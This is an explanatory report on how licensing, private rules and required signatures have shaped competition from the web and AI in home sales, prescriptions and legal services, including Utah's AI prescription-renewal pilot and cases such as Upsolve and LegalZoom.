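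The website grew quickly, but its market share levelled off after about three years. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné attribute this to slower sales and to the advantage of size, since buyers look where most of the homes are and sellers list where most of the buyers are. Mims (2010) reports in *The Superfluousness of Realtors* that Nevo did not expect such sites to replace the agents' database, because different sellers want different things. Most sellers stayed with agents even though the site needed nobody's permission to compete and charged far less. Some presumably thought a faster sale and help with the negotiation were worth paying for, since people rarely sell a house and mistakes are expensive.

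### What state laws added

Some states protect agents beyond the licence. In 2007, ten banned rebates, in which the buyer's agent refunds part of the commission to the buyer. Rebates let an agent compete on price without changing the commission offered in the database, so other agents have less opportunity to retaliate by steering buyers elsewhere. On an average home of $271,263 at a 5.1% commission, if the buyer's agent refunded half of their share, the buyer would get $3,459.

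Brokers were fairly open about why they liked rebate bans. When Kentucky's regulator asked whether to keep its ban, one broker predicted "a bidding war" if it were lifted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rebates Make Buying a Home Less Expensive*. Supporters told the FTC and Justice Department that the bans protect buyers from misleading offers and encourage them to choose an agent on quality. The agencies found no evidence that rebates had harmed anyone.

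The Justice Department sued the Kentucky regulator in 2005, and the regulator agreed to stop enforcing its ban on rebates. Firms then began to offer rebates, including one that gave buyers 1% of the price, so the ban had evidently been stopping them. Regulators in South Dakota, West Virginia and Tennessee dropped their bans after similar investigations. Federal antitrust law generally does not reach bans that a legislature itself passed, and these have been slower to disappear. The Consumer Federation of America's *State Support for Anti-Rebate Prohibitions Weakens* reports that Louisiana's attorney general decided in 2021 that the state's laws did not prohibit rebates to consumers after all, and that a federal court in Oregon rejected a lawsuit against that state's ban despite finding the arguments against it compelling.

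In 2007, eight states set minimum services that brokers had to provide, and two of them, Alabama and Missouri, also banned rebates. Missouri's minimum-service law made a broker with an exclusive contract present offers, help to negotiate and answer the client's questions. This hurt flat-fee brokers, who put a home in the database for a few hundred dollars and left the rest to the owner. Supporters said that ordinary sellers cannot manage a sale alone and that the buyer's agent ends up doing unpaid work for them. But a flat-fee broker in Texas pointed out that none of the more than 3,500 complaints the state's regulator received in 2004 concerned a firm like his. He had an interest in saying so, though officials in several other states also reported few or no such complaints.

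In the agencies' example, minimum-service laws account for little of what an owner pays to sell a home. The owner of a $271,263 home would pay $500 to a flat-fee broker and 2.5%, or $6,782, to the buyer's agent. A minimum-service law would add between $100 and $1,500. A traditional agent would cost 5%, or $13,563. Even in a state without such a law, the buyer's agent would receive 93% of what the owner paid when listing through a flat-fee broker.

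Private rules could do more damage than the statutes. The Austin Board of Realtors, which ran the local database, stopped sending homes to public websites if the owner had kept the right to sell without paying the broker. Flat-fee brokers mostly used such contracts, and within three months their share of all Austin listings fell from 18% to 2.5%. The FTC charged Austin and five other databases over such rules in 2006 and settled with all six. In 2005 the Justice Department had sued the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, over a policy that let traditional brokers keep their listings off the websites of internet-based rivals. The association settled in 2008.

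Comparing states tests the laws more directly. In a Federal Reserve note (2025) on two decades of listings, Banerjee and Paciorek compared states that ban rebates, or that require buyers to sign a contract with their agent, with states that do neither. After they controlled for home prices, advertised commissions did not differ significantly, according to the trade publication RISMedia. This is limited evidence about rebate bans, because agents pay rebates after the sale and the advertised rate would not show them. Still, commissions could evidently be uniform without those laws. Massachusetts was on neither the 2007 list of rebate bans nor the list of minimum-service laws, and nine in ten of its listings offered either 2% or 2.5%.

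### The 2024 settlement

Home sellers eventually sued over the private arrangement itself, and the National Association of Realtors settled in 2024. Since that August, agents may not advertise the buyer's agent's commission in the database, according to Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025). Buyers must also sign an agreement with an agent before the agent shows them homes. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026, according to Williams's *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga* (2026). Homie, a low-fee brokerage that had accused the association and several large brokerages of breaking antitrust law, lost a separate appeal the same month, according to Larsen's *Appeals Court Dismisses Homie’s Request to Reopen NAR Lawsuit* (2026).

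Commissions for buyers' agents have barely moved. The brokerage Redfin, which tracks completed sales, put the average at 2.36% in the third quarter of 2024, when the rules began. It was 2.43% by the following spring (Redfin, *Buyer's Agent Commissions Tick Up to Pre-NAR Settlement Levels*) and 2.42% in the third quarter of 2025 (Redfin, *The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly*, 2025). Axios quotes a fall in the total commission from 5.64% to 4.96% in the first months, but that figure covers both agents and comes from a different source, so it may reflect a different mix of sales. In December 2026, Ostrowski's *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* explained why buyers still had not saved anything.

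Only 7% of the housing counsellors surveyed for the Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026) said that their first-time buyers were paying lower commissions than clients a year earlier, according to Real Estate News (2026). The federation blames buyers' failure to negotiate and a gap in the settlement that lets agents tell each other their rates by any means except the database. The Federal Reserve comparison had hinted at this, since commissions were no lower in the 15 states that already required buyers' agreements.

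If steering on the posted offer were the only reason rates stayed high, removing the offer should have lowered them. Either agents still find out what commission a seller will pay, or habit and inexperience keep rates up even when they don't. The survey can't separate these explanations, and a year or two may be too short to change a custom that dates to 1913, when the agents' code of ethics told members to charge their local board's regular commission. *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents* (Burdick 2025) reports that more buyers now do without an agent.

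### AI in home sales

Software has so far changed how people search for homes more than how they buy and sell them. In October 2025 the property site Zillow launched an app inside ChatGPT that lets users ask for three-bedroom houses in a given town and see them in the conversation. But the listings still come largely from the brokers' databases, whose owners set terms for displaying them. An AI company that wants to show every home for sale must accept those terms or build up its own listings, as the Madison site did.

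Brokerages are also using AI to bring their agents more business. *AI Strategy* (2026) describes a system at Compass, a large American brokerage, that tells each agent which of their hundreds or thousands of contacts are likely to sell soon. Its planners assumed it would bring each of about 20,000 agents one extra sale a year, for a total of about $20 billion in sales and half a billion dollars in commissions. That is a commission of about 2.5% a sale, the most common rate in Boston in 1998, so the planners did not expect AI to lower what agents charge.

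The consultancy Alloy Advisors estimates that selling a $400,000 home costs $39,660, including $23,000 in commission. It argues that buyers and sellers with AI will press for lower commissions (Han, 2026, *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms*). Most sellers in Madison didn't use the cheap alternative available there, which is a reason for caution. But the Madison site only advertised the house. An AI system could also suggest a price, answer buyers at any hour and draft a counter-offer, which is much of what sellers pay an agent for.

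One way for a firm to sell homes with software and very few agents is to become a brokerage, which requires a licensed broker in each state and membership of the local databases. The licence would cost relatively little. Minimum-service laws might trouble the firm less than they troubled flat-fee brokers, since software can answer questions and relay offers at almost no cost. The Texas broker met his state's law partly with a standard sheet of answers and replies by email, and raised his price by $100. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept a chatbot's answer as the broker's own. Idaho's 2007 law was ambiguous even for human brokers, because it might have required them only to be available to handle offers.

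The firm could instead avoid needing a licence by selling tools to homeowners. An owner who uses a chatbot to sell their own home is not acting for anyone else, so the licensing rule should not apply to them. The company that provides the chatbot faces more legal risk. Several states wrote to ForSaleByOwner.com, a website for owners, demanding that it stop business until it had a licence, because its services amounted to an agent's. ForSaleByOwner.com sued California and won in 2004, because the state exempted newspapers that published the same kind of advertisements. A company whose AI only publishes listings could rely on that ruling, but not one whose AI negotiates the price for a fee, since newspapers don't do that.

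Fair-housing law also bars agents from steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from a neighbourhood because of their race or religion. *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot* (2024) warns that language models can reproduce this bias from their training data. The rule governs the conduct of whoever advises the buyer, so a count of licences would leave it out.

### What a licence count would have predicted

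Every state licenses real-estate agents, so a count of licensed workers would treat them as fully protected, like doctors, and correctly predict that they would survive the web. The reasoning would be wrong, though, because the licence let in so many newcomers that they competed away much of the gain from higher commissions. The count would also give Massachusetts the same score as Alabama, which banned rebates and set minimum services.

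Grading licences by how hard they are to get would measure the law better but make the forecast for real-estate agents worse. Their licence is easy to get and customers may legally do the work themselves, so the graded measure would predict weak protection and that customers would soon bypass agents. That prediction would have been wrong, because the strongest barriers were a database that brokers controlled and a payment that sellers were used to making.

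A forecaster who used only licence figures to predict AI deployment would make the same mistake. They would expect states to keep software out of home sales, but a technology company can meet the licensing rule by hiring a broker. Whether it can then undercut other agents depends more on the terms of several hundred local databases and on whether sellers keep paying the buyer's agent, neither of which appears in a table of licensed occupations.

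## Required signatures: opticians, pharmacists and prescribers

Homeowners can sell without an agent, but in the United States nobody may sell contact lenses or blood-pressure tablets to a customer until a licensed person has signed a prescription. Neither product needs a shop, since lenses are the same whoever sells them and tablets are easy to post. The required signature protects the middleman, and how much protection it gives depends on who keeps the signed prescription and what else the signer sells.

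### One prescription, step by step

When a doctor decides to put a patient on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, the law controls most of the steps before the patient takes the first tablet.

| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Examine the patient and choose the drug | A licensed prescriber, normally with a licence from the state where the patient is |
| Sign the prescription | The same prescriber |
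| Send it to the pharmacy | Anyone, and usually software |
| Check it for errors and approve the filled bottle | A licensed pharmacist |
| Count and label the tablets | A technician or machine, under a pharmacist's supervision |
| Advise the patient on taking them | A licensed pharmacist |
| Deliver the bottle | Anyone, including the post, if the pharmacy may serve that state |
| Renew the prescription when it runs out | A licensed prescriber |

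The internet took over the sending and some of the delivery, but not the steps reserved for licence holders. The last row of the table matters most for AI. A prescription often comes with several refills, which the pharmacist dispenses without asking anyone. Once those run out, a prescriber has to authorise a renewal, even if nothing about the patient has changed. News reports tend to call both refills and renewals "refills".

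### Contact lenses

American optometrists test eyes and prescribe lenses, and most also sell lenses. An optometrist who hands over a lens prescription may therefore lose a sale, whereas a family doctor usually loses nothing when a patient takes a prescription to a cheaper pharmacy.

Starting in 1978, the FTC required eye doctors to give patients a copy of their glasses prescription, but the rule didn't cover contact lenses. Some prescribers refused to release contact lens prescriptions, charged for them, or didn't respond when mail-order sellers, and later websites such as 1-800 Contacts, asked them to confirm one. In the 1990s a large group of states sued the leading lens makers and the American Optometric Association, alleging that they had agreed to keep lenses away from mail-order sellers. All the defendants had settled by 2001.

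Congress then passed the Fairness to Contact Lens Consumers Act, which took effect in February 2004. Prescribers must give patients a copy of their prescription whether or not they ask. A seller without a copy can send the details to the prescriber and treat the prescription as verified if the prescriber doesn't object within eight business hours. The signature is still compulsory, but a prescriber's failure to respond no longer blocks the sale.

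Optometrists complain that this lets sellers ship lenses on expired or wrong prescriptions, partly because automated calls are hard to follow. Online sellers complain that many patients still leave the examination without a copy of their prescription. In 2020 the FTC responded to both complaints by requiring sellers to record their automated calls and prescribers to collect a signed confirmation that the patient had received the prescription.

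James Cooper, then on the FTC's staff, compared prices for ten popular lenses in *Price Levels and Dispersion in Online and Offline Markets for Contact Lenses* (2006). Offline sellers charged about 11% more on average, though wholesale clubs were cheaper than the websites. Online and mail-order sellers had perhaps a tenth of the market when the law passed and about a sixth a decade later. That is slow growth for a light, standard product that people buy repeatedly, and some of it would have happened without the law as people got used to buying online. Releasing prescriptions let patients buy from sellers other than their prescriber, but most still bought from a shop.

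Some companies also tried to make the examination cheaper. Opternative, a Chicago start-up, sold an online vision test and sent the results to an ophthalmologist, a medical doctor who specialises in eyes, to sign. Optometrists objected that an examination in person also catches glaucoma and signs of diabetes, and the company answered that its test was for healthy adults and did not replace an eye-health examination. In 2016 South Carolina's legislature overrode its governor's veto to ban prescriptions based solely on such a test, and Georgia passed a similar law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Opternative in 2017 that the test needed clearance, which the company, by then called Visibly, obtained in 2022.

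A licensed doctor signed every Opternative prescription, but the state laws still stopped the company because they specified what the doctor had to do before signing. An AI system that prepares work for a professional to sign could face the same kind of law.

### Pharmacies

Every state licenses pharmacies, and most also require a licence from out-of-state pharmacies that post medicines to their residents. A national mail-order pharmacy therefore has to satisfy dozens of boards. This adds work but has largely not kept such pharmacies out of the market. Large mail-order pharmacies grew before the web, mostly by filling repeat prescriptions for insurers, and Amazon entered the business in 2018 by buying PillPack, which already had licences across the country.

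Many states limit how many technicians one pharmacist may supervise. California long allowed only one for a pharmacist working alone, while other states set no limit. Supporters say a pharmacist who oversees too many people will miss errors, and critics say the limit mainly makes dispensing more expensive. In remote dispensing, a technician fills the bottle in a small town while a pharmacist elsewhere checks it by video. North Dakota began allowing this in 2001 to keep rural pharmacies open. Some states that followed permit a remote site only if it is some distance from an ordinary pharmacy, a rule that protects existing pharmacies as well as patients.

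Limits on technicians don't apply to machines, so they may encourage pharmacies to automate counting. The pharmacist's final check is the harder constraint, because software can flag a dangerous combination of drugs but a pharmacist still has to approve the bottle.

### Germany's two markets

In January 2004 Germany lifted its ban on pharmacies selling prescription and non-prescription medicines by post. A Dutch firm, DocMorris, had been sending medicines across the border since 2000. Online sellers went on to take roughly a fifth of the non-prescription market, but two decades later they still had only about 1% of prescription sales.

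The paper prescription seems to have been a bigger reason than price. A patient had to post the doctor's original and wait, while the nearest pharmacy could usually fill it the same day. Germany fixes a single price for each prescription medicine, but in 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled that the fixed prices did not bind pharmacies in other EU countries. Those pharmacies could then offer German patients a bonus, yet their share barely moved. In 2020 Germany banned the bonuses for patients with statutory insurance.

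Germany made electronic prescriptions compulsory for most patients in January 2024, and a few months later patients could redeem them by holding their insurance card to a phone. Online sales of prescription medicines then grew quickly, though their share remained in the low single digits in 2025. Germany still required a doctor's signature but made it easier to send, which suggests that much of the delay came from the old way of sending it.

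### Telehealth without state borders

An American doctor generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is located, even for a video call. Nearly every state suspended that rule in some form in the spring of 2020 because of Covid, and most had brought it back by 2023. The suspension and return of the rule are about as close as this subject comes to an experiment with licensing.

In *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Mehrotra and colleagues analyzed claims from the first half of 2021 to Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. About 8.4 million patients had at least one telehealth visit, and 5% of them saw a clinician in another state. More than half of the out-of-state visits were by patients living near a state border, and in over 60% of all out-of-state visits, the patient had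 already seen the same clinician in person.

Once the rule was lifted, patients mostly used video to keep seeing doctors they already had, rather than to shop for new ones nationwide. When the waivers lapsed, some patients drove over a state line and took the call from a parked car. The study is a limited test because it is a snapshot taken while many waivers were in force, and some of the clinicians would have held licences in both states anyway. Medicare patients are also older than most, and younger people might have shopped around more.

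Total telehealth visits by Medicare patients rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to nearly 53 million in 2020. Most of that growth happened within states, where licensing had never been a barrier. Medicare had begun to pay for visits from home, and patients were afraid of waiting rooms. A forecaster who had treated state licences as the main barrier to telehealth would have missed the greater effect of Medicare's payment rule.

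### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Renewing an old prescription is the most routine act that the law reserves for prescribers, and in January 2026 Utah became the place to test whether an AI system could do it. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Doctronic, a start-up with a medical chatbot, avoided the state restriction through a regulatory sandbox, which suspends certain rules for approved firms while the regulator collects data. Utah's legislature set up the sandbox in 2024. The office that runs it can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

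The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), dates from October 2025 and ran for twelve months. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal. It makes a similar promise to any clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The renewal still goes out under a physician's name, but in the later phases the AI system makes the decision and the physician need not have looked at the renewal.

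The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks this information against Surescripts, a national network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit the guidelines, the system sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians.

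According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the original list had 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances and injectables. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

Physicians' checks were to loosen in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician's check |
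|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

The state later made it harder to move to phase 2. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move. But 250 prescriptions are too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, a run of 250 would contain no such errors about 78% of the time, and the 1,250 cases in the first two phases together would contain none about 29% of the time.

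### What the first results show

The state published five months of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referred cases did not need a physician.

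For every 100 requests, the system would have renewed 72, including six or seven that a physician would have held up. It also sent physicians about nine requests that they considered safe to renew. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This method favors the system, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also have sent the second physician some cases that the first had approved. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

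About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

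Before launch, Doctronic had offered the state its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits as evidence. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and Deseret News (2026) repeated the 99% figure when the pilot was announced. The 91% from Utah is the better guide, because the company's founders co-wrote the study and urgent care raises different questions from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

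In August 2026, seven months after launch, physicians were still checking and approving every prescription renewal decision made by Doctronic's system. The pilot's twelve-month term ended in October, and in late November the office's published answers still described any continuation as its decision. If the pilot has stalled, the reason is caution, since the state had already waived the licensing rule.

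### The objections and the state's replies

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which the board says it learned of only after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argue that overseeing refills is "reserved" for licensed practitioners and that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

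The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role is advisory. Physician review of every renewal is a good defence of phase 1, but it doesn't answer the board's worry about phase 3, when physicians would see perhaps one renewal in ten. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

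The more technical complaint is that the system has too little information. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their blood tests, blood pressure or hospital letters. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replies that human renewals are often based on no more information than that. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber, and busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, without requiring either.

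The comparison with pharmacists is limited, as the memorandum acknowledges. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them, and a full record matters most in long-term illness. The memorandum also relies on the claim that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later it calls for blood tests on file for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone or any of several blood thinners, all of which were on the list. I trust the later pages more because they deal with particular drugs.

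A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) objected that Doctronic's system cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. The doctor who wrote the original prescription may also not know about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, but reports each renewal to Surescripts, where a connected clinic can find it. Unless the patient mentions the renewal, the doctor has to look for it.

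The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June with concerns about the pilot. It urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, and for any AI used in care to meet established medical standards. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which offers some reassurance on safety. But that result mostly describes typical cases, and determining whether patients do as well on the system's renewals as on a doctor's would require comparing their health.

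The objection about liability changed most. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, argued that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. The state's review then found that the company's terms of service included a statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office proposed deleting the statement and exempting renewals from the cap. It now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that each must insure itself against mistakes by its AI or set aside money to cover them.

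Mello also warned that once a state has accepted such a system, its maker may extend it with less scrutiny. The sandbox has grown. Legion Health has a second renewal pilot, which excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics and refers any patient with signs of suicidality to a clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One company, Nolla Health, may have its AI write first prescriptions for mild acne, though two physicians must initially approve each one. But these pilots have separate agreements with their own limits, so this growth is not quite the extension Mello described. Around 40 more proposals were waiting when officials briefed the medical board with slides that listed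 "disintermediation of trusted providers" among the risks.

### Federal law

A state can waive only its own rules. Federal law also requires a licensed practitioner to authorize prescription drugs, and the FDA regulates medical software. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah for now, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots depend on that position, which could change under a later administration.

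David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would let AI systems qualify as prescribers. Each system would need authorisation from the state and approval from the FDA, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill went to the House energy and commerce committee and lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would not force any state to accept AI prescribers, so a company would still have to persuade each state, as mail-order pharmacies did.

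Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants a common standard for it, modelled on doctors' training and examinations. Utah is considering something similar. Under one option in its slides, an AI system would have to pass an FDA evaluation and then a "digital residency" under state supervision before it got a licence. The licence would protect the makers of approved systems from competition by unapproved ones, giving them the same reason as any other licence holder to keep the standard high.

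## Work reserved by the courts: lawyers, court reporters and notaries

A prescription needs a licensed person only at certain steps, and Utah could waive one of them for software. American lawyers have broader protection. Nobody may tell a particular person how to handle their legal problem unless a lawyer takes responsibility for the advice, and in New York this applies even if the advice is free. Court reporters, who take down what people say at hearings, and notaries, who witness signatures, have narrower protections. All three trades deal mostly in words and records, which computers handle well.

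### What counts as practising law

State courts and legislatures define the practice of law loosely. It includes speaking for someone else in court and, usually, drafting legal documents for them or advising them on their rights. A state bar (the lawyers' professional body), a committee appointed by the state's supreme court, or the attorney general enforces the rules, and in many states offenders risk criminal charges. In one odd result, according to a law-journal article by Spahn, Virginia's bar decided in 1994 that a non-lawyer could give a company legal advice and call herself its general counsel.

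The ban on unlicensed legal practice is newer than the profession. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court refused a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it, reasoning that clients needed protection from unskilled helpers. Illinois barred corporations from providing legal services in 1917, after they had begun to compete for lawyers' business.

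People may represent themselves, so the ban on practising law without a licence applies to whoever helps them. Techdirt's *Making A Will With Quicken WillMaker Is Unauthorized Practice Of Law?* describes a court's finding that an insurance agent practised law by filling in the blanks of a will program for a client, who could lawfully have typed the same answers herself.

Publishers have more freedom because a book does not apply the law to any one reader's facts. Software is harder to classify because the same program, sold to everyone, can produce a different document for each user.

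Lawyers defend the ban on unlicensed legal practice with the usual argument for licensing, that customers cannot judge quality. They add that a lawyer owes the client confidentiality and can lose the licence for misconduct. Critics reply that most people with everyday legal problems never hire a lawyer, so the ban often leaves them with no advice.

### Software that filled in the form

Quicken Family Lawyer, a 1990s program, supplied dozens of legal forms and adapted them to the user's answers to its questions. Texas has a committee of six lawyers and three lay members that enforces its practice-of-law statute, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. The committee sued the program's publisher. *Texas Judge Bans Law Software* (Oakes, 1999) reported that a federal judge in Dallas stopped the company from distributing the program in January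 1999. According to Casebriefs' summary, the principle was that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill.

The ban lasted about five months. In the summer of 1999, Texas legislators changed the statute so that selling software no longer counts as practising law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban. The exemption's wording might cover a chatbot that carries the same notice, though the legislators had in mind programs with a fixed list of questions.

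LegalZoom took the same idea online in 2001, with a website where customers answer questions and receive a finished will or company filing. *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom* (2019) cites a Harris poll in which 76% of Americans aged 18–54 said they would use online legal services to save money. But LegalZoom had to settle its legal position state by state.

| State | How the dispute ended | What LegalZoom could do afterwards |
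|---|---|---|
| Missouri | A federal judge let customers pursue their claim that the document service was legal practice, and the company settled in 2011 | Sell documents, after changes to its service there |
| South Carolina | The state supreme court accepted in 2014 that the interactive forms were not legal practice | Carry on as before |
| North Carolina | The bar and the company settled in 2015 | Sell documents, if a local lawyer had reviewed the templates and customers saw a warning |

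The North Carolina dispute began in 2008 and moved toward settlement only after a 2015 US Supreme Court ruling gave LegalZoom grounds for an antitrust claim. The Court held that a state licensing board run by members of the profession can break antitrust law if the state does not actively supervise it. LegalZoom sued the bar for $10.5 million within months, and the two sides settled that autumn. The legislature put similar terms into law the next year.

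These disputes affected the form of LegalZoom's service more than its growth. LegalZoom could sell a will in every state, but its staff could not tell a customer whether a trust would suit them better.

Florida was less accommodating to TIKD, a company that let drivers photograph a traffic ticket and pay a fixed fee, then hired a licensed lawyer to contest it. In 2021 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that TIKD was practising law, although licensed lawyers did all the legal work, and the company had to stop. In Florida, then, having a lawyer handle every case does not protect a company that sells legal help unless lawyers also own it.

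### Free advice in New York

About a quarter of the cases in New York's courts are suits to collect consumer debts, and many people lose because they never answer, according to Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief*. The state offers a simple form for raising defences. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers such as the Reverend John Udo-Okon to give people free advice on filling it in. Giving that advice would have been a crime, so Upsolve sued in 2022, arguing that it was free speech.

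The first judge agreed and barred the state from enforcing its rules against the programme. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed his decision. It accepted that the rules restrict speech, but held that they do so regardless of the adviser's opinion or message. Courts judge such "content-neutral" rules more leniently. The state has to show only that the rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than it needs to.

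Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints his reasoning. Upsolve may post its training guide online, including all its advice on when to raise each defence, but it may not advise a specific person about their case. To give that advice, a volunteer can complete two semesters of law school and join an approved, lawyer-run programme.

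Kaplan ruled without evidence on whether the volunteers' advice was good, because the question was how the rule works for advisers in general. The ruling therefore allows New York to keep its ban but does not settle whether the ban helps debtors. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal-aid and civil-rights organisations backed the state, while the NAACP and libertarian groups backed Upsolve.

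On 30 March the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has appealed against Kaplan's dismissal to the Second Circuit, where Shapiro and Burrus argue in support of Upsolve that the state should have to prove harm.

Software could fall on either side of Kaplan's line. New York could hardly stop a company from publishing a guide that an AI system wrote, but a chatbot that reads the same guide and tells a debtor which boxes fit their case looks much more like Upsolve's volunteer.

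### Korea's bar and LawTalk

LawTalk, a South Korean website that opened in 2014, listed licensed lawyers, who paid a fixed fee to advertise. Clients chose a lawyer and paid them directly, and LawTalk itself gave no legal advice. Korean law forbids taking a commission for referring clients, and prosecutors repeatedly found that LawTalk had not broken this rule.

The Korean Bar Association could not prosecute LawTalk, but it could discipline its own members. In 2021 it changed its advertising rules to ban lawyers from joining such platforms, and it later punished 123 of them. About half of LawTalk's roughly 4,000 lawyers left. The Constitutional Court struck down part of the rules in 2022, and the competition authority fined the bar in 2023, though the bar contested the fine. That September a justice ministry committee cancelled all 123 punishments.

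LawTalk could keep operating as before, but it had lost more than two years. The bar argued in its defence that a platform with enough lawyers would come to control their work and prices, a complaint many hotels and restaurants make about platforms. The bar used the same disciplinary power against AI. Daeryook & Aju, a large Seoul law firm, launched a free chatbot for legal questions in March 2024 and closed it that October after the bar started disciplinary proceedings. A licensed firm ran the chatbot, so a rule against unlicensed practice would not have predicted its closure.

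### Letting outsiders own law firms

A technology company can enter home sales by hiring a broker, but most American states prevent it from entering legal work the same way by limiting who can own law firms and barring lawyers from sharing fees with outsiders. These rules exist because an owner with no duties to the client might press the lawyers to settle early or cut corners. Some start-ups avoid these limits by leaving ownership of the law firm to lawyers and setting up a separate company that supplies the firm with software and staff for a fee.

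Utah's supreme court relaxed its limits on law firm ownership and its ban on unlicensed practice in August 2020, more than five years before the state's first prescribing pilot. The court's regulatory sandbox lets approved organisations have outside owners, or use non-lawyers and software to give legal advice. According to an early report summarised by Libertas Institute, the sandbox had received more than 30 applications and 12 companies were taking part. About 40 organisations had approval by mid-2022. The court then tightened the entry conditions, and the Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* lists seven organisations. One is Rasa Legal, whose software and non-lawyer staff help people clear old criminal records.

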